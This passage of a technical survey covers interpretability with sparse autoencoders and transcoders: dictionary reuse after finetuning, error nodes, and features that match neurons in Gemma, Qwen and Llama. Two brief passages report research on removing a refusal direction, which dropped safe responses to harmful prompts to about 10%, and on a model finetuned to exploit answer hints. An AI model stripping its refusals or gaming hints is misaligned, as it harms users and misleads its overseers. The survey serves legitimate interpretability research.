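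O'Neill and colleagues expect narrower training text to reduce feature splitting and absorption. A commenter in the online discussion of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that a very narrow dataset would instead cause more splitting, because it would leave spare features for niche combinations. Both views are plausible, and the medical study doesn't measure either effect directly. Olah's result is another reason for caution, because a small dataset of similar questions is likely to repeat phrases more often than general text does.

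### Reusing a dictionary after finetuning

Training new transcoders for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often want to use existing ones on a finetuned model. Kissane and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with SAEs in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B preserved the chat models' predictions about as well as SAEs trained on the chat models. The base-model SAEs failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during finetuning. They also failed on a small number of tokens with extremely large activations, which the researchers removed from most of their tests.

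Those tests mostly used web text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of new text and a new model separately. They trained TopK SAEs on web text at three depths in each of six base models. Testing these SAEs on conversations instead of web text raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

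The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the base models' own training data. That would explain why the base and chat models are similar, but it's less clear why an SAE trained on web text reconstructs conversations so well.

A feature's label may not carry over to a finetuned model, even when reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues compared the base and chat models on identical tokens where their activations clearly differed. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that finetuning makes existing features fire in new contexts. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 features for each model that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. The two sets shared only five features. A label based on the base model's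 examples could therefore be wrong in a graph of the chat model, even if the error nodes are small.

The chat model's 64 features gave a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. The researchers conclude that finetuning mostly reuses existing concepts. However, the features left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and the SAE was trained only on web text. The earlier Qwen results suggest that an SAE trained on conversations might have represented refusal with far fewer features, so the need for 64 could be due to the SAE as much as to how the model works.

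Transcoder studies have the same mismatch. For example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) studies written-out reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. In the 2026 workshop paper *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied CLTs trained on the original Gemma 3 1B to a version finetuned to exploit answer hints. They found new computation concentrated in layers 20 to 23, but the CLTs couldn't separate hint use from harmless format changes because the hint-specific signal was about a tenth of the total change.

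Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid reusing an old dictionary by training a new one only on what finetuning changed. They keep the base model's MLP and add a small transcoder, which they call an adapter:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{finetuned}}(x).$$

Hu and colleagues trained adapters with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers to make the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B match those of a version finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The adapters were trained on reasoning by a different model, QwQ-32B, but tested on text from the finetuned model itself. To estimate how much error this difference in training data would cause, they also finetuned the MLPs directly, without sparsity. The table shows how often the most likely next token under each method differed from the finetuned model's.

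| MLPs used | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base MLPs | 28.5% |
| Base MLPs and adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| Base MLPs and adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Directly finetuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The densest adapters are only 0.7 percentage points worse than MLPs with no sparsity limit, so most of their remaining error probably comes from the training data or the length of training. Letting more features be active would help little.

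An adapter graph covers less than an ordinary attribution graph, because its features represent only what finetuning changed in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues used adapter graphs to trace why the model writes hesitation words such as "wait", and found about 5,600 relevant features, 2.4% of the total. Without these features, responses were less than half as long, and accuracy didn't fall on three of four benchmarks.

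The paper also classified a sample of the features, of which only 8.6% concerned reasoning behaviour and 37% technical content. It suggests that finetuning may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning structure. But a dictionary has more features for what is common in its training text, so these proportions also depend on what the transcripts were about.

### Graph scores on familiar text

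Replacement and completeness scores depend on the prompts as well as the transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues took the 100 prompts for their Qwen3-8B graphs from a held-out part of their training mixture. This is a fair way to compare sparsity rules, but the scores may be too high for unusual prompts. Their filter for easy predictions doesn't make the rest of a prompt unfamiliar.

The SAE results give a rough idea of the possible difference. In the Qwen 1.5 experiment, training on the wrong kind of text raised unexplained variance by about a third. If the error nodes' share of each node's input rose by the same proportion, from 10% to 13%, the error-free influence along the four-link path in the earlier example would fall from 0.66 to $0.87^4 \approx 0.57$. This estimate assumes that the influence of error nodes grows in proportion to reconstruction error, which nobody seems to have tested on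 unfamiliar prompts.

Zhuo and colleagues also excluded outlier tokens (those with activations over 20 times the average, mostly first tokens) from evaluation as well as training, although every prompt has a first token. The Llama transcoders for studying reasoning were likewise trained without the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence, because including it made training unstable. Removing such tokens is practical, but it means the published reconstruction error doesn't cover those positions.

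In some models, the affected tokens aren't only at the beginning. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 46% of the tokens with extreme activations were line breaks. Only about one token in 1,000 had extreme activations, but when Kissane and colleagues inserted an SAE from the other version of a model, its errors on these tokens spread to later parts of the computation. Line breaks could matter for graphs of chat models because many chat formats put one just before the answer.

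Average scores can also hide errors on memorised text. Lange remarks that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which is surprising because these should be the easiest. Olah's toy model also suggests that error should be low on text that recurs in the transcoder's training set. Perhaps the language model memorised these sequences from its own, much larger training set, and they were rare or absent in the transcoder's. A first test would be to count how often they occur in each training set.

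### Checking a single prompt

A researcher can look for a mismatch without retraining anything by working out where the error influence starts. With $B$ for the influence matrix, $t$ for the output and $r_{l,p}$ for the error node at layer $l$ and token position $p$, the error influence from one position is

$$E_p = \sum_l B_{t,\,r_{l,p}} .$$

The influence from errors, added over all positions, equals one minus the replacement score. Suppose the replacement score is 0.60, and errors at the position of a drug name account for 0.25 of the remaining 0.40. If the name's embedding contributes only 0.05, errors make up 83% of the influence that starts at that position. The graph then leaves out most of what the model does there, even if its overall score is typical. The missing concept may be something other than the drug, because attention may have brought information from earlier words to that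 position.

It also helps to compare the transcoder's reconstruction error on the prompt with its average on the training text, layer by layer:

$$\rho_p^{\,l} = \frac{\|y_p^l - \hat y_p^{\,l}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,\|y^l - \hat y^{\,l}\|^2} .$$

A ratio of 3 means the error is three times the usual size, which may still be common if errors vary a lot between tokens. The researcher should also check what share of training tokens have an error at least as large. Tokens with large MLP outputs tend to have large errors too, so it's best to compare the token with others whose outputs are of similar size.

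Neither check would detect a datapoint feature, since it leaves no error. To test a suspicious feature, a researcher can make small random changes to the MLP's input at the token where the feature is active, then measure how differently the MLP and the transcoder respond. Jacobian matching penalises the same difference, but measuring it on one prompt takes little compute. Superposition prevents a perfect match even for good features, so the researcher also needs to measure the difference on ordinary tokens in the same layer for comparison.

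Tracing the prompt again with a dictionary trained on similar text is the most informative check, but it also takes the most compute. If influence moves from error nodes to a new feature, the first dictionary probably lacked the concept that feature represents. If a feature for one exact phrase disappears when the phrase no longer recurs in the training text, it was probably a datapoint feature. Changing the random seed can also change many nodes, so the comparison needs a third dictionary, trained on the original text with a different seed.

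Finetuning an existing dictionary may take less training than building the second one from scratch. For Mistral-7B's chat version, Kissane and colleagues finetuned the base model's SAE on 5 million tokens and got about the same reconstruction quality as with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. But a finetuned dictionary starts with the old features, so a node may appear in both graphs only because the finetuning was too short to change its feature.

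## Transcoder features that match the model's own neurons

Retrained dictionaries can match each other for reasons unrelated to the model. The model's neurons are a more independent reference because they stay the same no matter which transcoder a researcher trains. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that copy single neurons, then tested whether the remaining features correspond to something the MLP computes.

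### What counts as a match

Gemma, Qwen and Llama models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the stream along two directions, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU that returns roughly $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. A strong activation is therefore close to the product $gu$. The neuron multiplies its output direction by $a$ and adds the result to the MLP's output.

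A transcoder feature reads only one direction, while a neuron reads two, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, so comparing them requires a single direction for the neuron. Let $g$ and $u$ be the input's dot products with $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. If both are 3, the activation is about 9. Raising both by 1 gives about 16, while raising $g$ and lowering $u$ by 1 gives about 8. When $u$ is positive, the neuron thus responds mostly to the sum $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$. When $u$ is negative, it responds mostly to the difference $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$ and writes in the opposite direction. Each neuron therefore counts as two possible features, one for each sign of $u$.

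In a neuron feature, the encoder resembles one of these combined directions and the decoder resembles the same neuron's output direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a separate cluster, so the threshold is not arbitrary.

A feature matches a neuron only if both its encoder and decoder directions match the neuron's. In a sample of features with closely matching decoders, when the encoder cosine was above 0.85, the neuron's activation almost perfectly predicted whether the feature fired. When the cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction was little better than chance.

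### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features in 13 public transcoders, two of which are CLTs. The table lists nine of the 13. The first two columns of numbers are for the layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Transcoder | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, second half |
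|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 28.7% | 49.3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The claim that they account for over half of activations in late layers depends on the threshold and on which layers are included. It holds for 10 of the 13 transcoders by the looser count and 7 by the stricter one.

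The share of transcoder features that match a neuron rises with the size of the Gemma model, partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders all have 262,000 features. Many neurons must also have several features for the same sign, since a layer of Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 after splitting by sign, but about 97,000 features that match one. Neurons in the 4B model rarely have more than one feature per sign, but that may not be true of larger models.

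Someone reading a graph sees only the features that survive pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced up to 200 short prompts with each of nine transcoders and kept the 10, 25 or 100 most influential features per token. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up between 41% and 77% of the feature nodes for every transcoder except the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, where they made up about 38%. In the first third, their share never exceeded 33% and mostly fell as pruning became stricter. The early steps of a graph therefore have the weakest connection to individual neurons. One possible reason is that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make copying them less useful in training.

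A neuron feature takes its directions from the model, but it still depends partly on training because the transcoder's threshold determines on which tokens it becomes a node. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active in the layer.

### Comparing responses to small changes

A feature could match no single neuron and still describe the MLP correctly. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the MLP's Jacobian, its matrix of responses to small input changes, with the transcoder's. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

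$$\cos(J_{\text{MLP}}, J_{\text{TC}}) = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}}, J_{\text{TC}}\rangle_F}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}.$$

A single feature with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ contributes the matrix $d e^{\top}$, and its alignment reduces to

$$\frac{d^{\top} J_{\text{MLP}}\, e}{\|d\|\,\|e\|\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F}.$$

The numerator measures how far the MLP's output moves along the decoder direction when the input moves slightly along the encoder direction. The feature scores well if the MLP converts movement along the encoder direction into movement along the decoder direction.

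On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one of Google DeepMind's transcoders had an alignment of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. The other five Gemma 3 transcoders tested showed the same pattern in late layers, except that the remaining features had higher alignment in the last few layers, for unknown reasons.

With about 50 active features, the transcoder's matrix has a rank of at most 50, far below what the MLP's can have, so a score of 0.3 is better than it sounds. For example, if the MLP responded equally to 100 separate directions and a transcoder reproduced nine of them perfectly, the alignment would be $\sqrt{9/100} = 0.3$. The actual transcoders still scored lower than their sparsity allowed. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, equal in number to the transcoder's active features, gave an alignment 0.1 to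 0.2 higher in late layers, not far below that of the best possible matrix of that rank.

Spreading over many neurons doesn't by itself lower a feature's score, even though the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose ten active neurons each read one direction and write another, and all these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. A feature that copies one neuron scores $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and so does a feature that reads the sum of the ten input directions and writes the sum of the ten output directions. The 0.05 is therefore evidence against the remaining features.

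The evidence is weaker if neurons represent several concepts at once. The Jacobian then includes responses for all of them, and a feature that copies a neuron's whole mixture of concepts can score higher than one that isolates a single concept. Olah's doubts about matching Jacobians during training come from the same problem.

Testing with small changes can also miss what a feature does. Suppose two neurons together give an output that rises from 0 to 1 as some quantity goes from 1 to 2, then stays at 1. When the quantity is 3, a small change has no effect, so the test doesn't credit a feature that correctly adds 1 to the output. Removing the concept altogether would reduce the output by 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order faithfulness, not the response to interventions. They also used this test to compare neuron features with the remaining features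 only for JumpReLU transcoders.

### Starting the encoders at neuron directions

Features that matched no neuron stayed closer to their random initial values in the TopK runs than in the JumpReLU run. How close they stay therefore depends on the training recipe, and the number of features that match a neuron might too.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by initialising each encoder vector to a randomly chosen neuron's direction plus a little noise, and each decoder vector to zero. In a transcoder with 256,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of encoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. The table compares an ordinary run, a run with this initialisation, and a third design in which each feature is assigned to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. KL divergence measures how much the model's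 predictions change when transcoders replace its MLPs.

| Training, with 32 active features | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoders start at neurons | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features can fire only with their neuron | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |

The neuron start raised the error by only 0.014, slightly improved the other two measures, and left fewer dead features. But much of the jump from 11% to 92% comes from the start itself, since training tends to leave TopK encoders near where they began. The decoders had to learn their directions from zero, and a similar share, 93%, ended with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron. Yet 69% of the features in the neuron-start run fail the full test, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.6 for the same neuron. So many of the matches must be weak, or pair the encoder with one neuron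 and the decoder with another.

These runs are still good evidence that the loss doesn't determine the features. Two dictionaries for the same MLP can have nearly equal errors even if most encoders in one point towards neurons and few in the other do. A graph from the first would be easier to relate to the model's weights, but nobody seems to have traced the same prompts with both. Comparing seeds would not show which dictionary is better, because two runs that start at neuron directions would share features simply because they started in the same place.

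The scale of the initial weights also matters. The JumpReLU code normally initializes encoders with smaller weights in wider dictionaries. With 1 million features, this initialization and the sparsity penalty left 66% of the features that matched no neuron with near-zero decoder weights, while every feature that matched a neuron stayed alive. The TopK code initializes encoders at the same scale at every width, and nearly all its features kept firing.

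### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B allows a more direct test, because Feucht and colleagues had already traced it largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons write mostly into a 16-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional stream, and their activations repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 as the numbers increase. When Shabalin and Piotrowski set all 28 to zero, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 23.6%.

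They then searched a public transcoder with 131,072 features for decoders that write into the same 16 dimensions. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those dimensions, the selection score is

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\|R^{\top} d\|}{\|d\|},$$

the fraction of the decoder's length that lies inside them. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$, and the cutoff was 0.4. This selected 87 features. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and 24 matched less well, with particularly low similarity between encoders.

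Over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons. This transcoder evidently did not replace the periodic neurons with a lookup table of separate sums, although attribution graphs of addition in other models show such tables. The next table gives the accuracy after removing each group's contribution to the MLP's output.

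| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Remove the 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| Remove the 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| Remove all 87 | 30.6% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 23.6% |

Removing all 87 features does almost as much damage as silencing the neurons, so the transcoder captures most of this mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the effect to the 63 close matches and consider the 24 weaker ones artefacts of incomplete training. The results don't fully support this. Removing the 63 alone lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points and removing the 24 alone barely changes it, but removing both lowers it by 64 points. Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other, keeping many answers correct. If so, a researcher who tests one group at a time would wrongly dismiss the weaker matches.

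The selection rule also limits the result, because it finds only features that write where the 28 neurons write. It would miss any feature that contributes to addition in some other way.

A second case study concerns features that track how many characters a line already contains, which a model needs to know to break lines. Of the eight clearest such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activation pattern of a single neuron. A looser filter over all layers selected 142 features, of which only 27 were neuron features, so the match may hold mainly for the clearest examples.

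### Tracing with neurons instead of features

If neuron features are the most reliable part of a transcoder, a researcher could leave out the transcoder and trace the neurons themselves. The nodes would then not depend on a transcoder's seed, width or layer span. Ameisen and colleagues write that their method can still give useful insights with neurons in place of transcoder features, though their comparison favoured CLTs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison only switched off weakly active neurons and didn't run the tracing algorithm on neurons.

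Arora and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They ranked the nodes by influence, left the highest-ranked ones unchanged and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. When they set those 200 to their averages and left the rest unchanged, nearly all of the preference disappeared. Circuits made of SAE features on the MLP outputs had to be about the same size.

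Earlier work had found neurons much worse, partly because it treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as the neurons. The activations inside the MLP each pass through the nonlinear function separately, which gives them a special role in the network that the output coordinates don't have. Switching to these inner activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

The remaining improvement came from how Arora and colleagues calculate influence. They freeze attention and normalisation much as in an ordinary attribution graph, but a gated neuron's activation is still a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the activation is about 6. Tracing through both factors assigns 6 to the gate direction and 6 to the up direction, for a total of 12, so they halve both contributions to bring the total back to 6.

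Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So the intermediate step that transcoder graphs show for this prompt also exists in at least one model's neurons. But they chose the 23 neurons by hand and may have picked ones that fit the groups they expected. They also say that neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily. Automatic grouping could help, and the method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* works on neurons as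 well as transcoder features, though it ignores each unit's layer and token position.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders as replacements for the MLPs. Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer worked badly at first, with an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though their FVU was still substantially worse. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on predictions.

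The comparison isn't quite even, because the correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Similar finetuning brought the predictions of Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders closer to the original model's. A fair test would give both methods the same training objective. The correction also changes the neurons' output directions, so it adds trained weights to the neuron basis.

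Graph scores also don't determine whether transcoders or neurons are the better choice. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons on 30 prompts, but TopK transcoders did not. Keeping every neuron would give a perfect score of 1 but would make the graph far larger.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

The best evidence that transcoders add something beyond the model's own neurons comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on two-word phrases such as "social security". They checked whether the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature or neuron contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for a Google DeepMind transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, and in none for the model's neurons.

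This advantage depends on training, since transcoders for Qwen 3 4B did far worse on the same test, even with Matryoshka training. A classifier that combined eight neurons detected the phrases almost perfectly, so the neurons do contain the information, but a graph with one node per neuron would have no "social security" node. The test also covers only the first six layers, where neuron features are least common. On 113 broader detection tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, single neurons did at least as well as transcoder features.

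In a second example, the prompt asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B respond to it. One also fires on "transparent", another on other colours, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted". One TopK transcoder has a feature that fires specifically on "red". Its decoder has a cosine of 0.73 with the first neuron's output direction and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions. The feature may isolate a concept that the model represents only through a combination of neurons, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

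Neither example shows that the model itself uses the concept as a separate step. A transcoder can detect "social security" because doing so lowers its error, even if later layers respond only to the individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features. They also don't explain why many features that match no neuron reappear across JumpReLU seeds, which makes those features hard to attribute to random initialization.

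### Neuron matches in cross-layer transcoders

A neuron writes to the stream once, in its own layer, while a CLT feature can also write to the outputs of later MLPs. In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of a feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers. With $d^{\,l'}$ for the decoder of a layer-$l$ feature that writes to layer $l'$, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_{l' > l}\|d^{\,l'}\|^2}{\sum_{l' \ge l}\|d^{\,l'}\|^2}.$$

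The larger the share of a feature's output that went to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. That share was mostly above 0.8 for features that matched no neuron, and about 0.5 for a group of matching features in late layers.

For comparison, a feature that reads at the 19th of 26 layers and writes equally to all eight available layers would have a share of 7/8, or 0.875. Features without a matching neuron therefore spread their output almost evenly. Even the matching features have about half of their squared decoder length in layers where the neuron writes nothing. Those parts of the decoder must stand in for what later MLPs do in response to the neuron.

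Shabalin and Piotrowski read this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation, in line with the concerns of Lange and colleagues. But a feature that several layers build together would produce the same pattern, because it would involve many neurons in different layers and might resemble none of them closely. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could silence the neurons in the later layers that a feature writes to. If a later MLP produces the feature's contribution only after reading an earlier MLP's output, the CLT has merged steps that the model performs in sequence.
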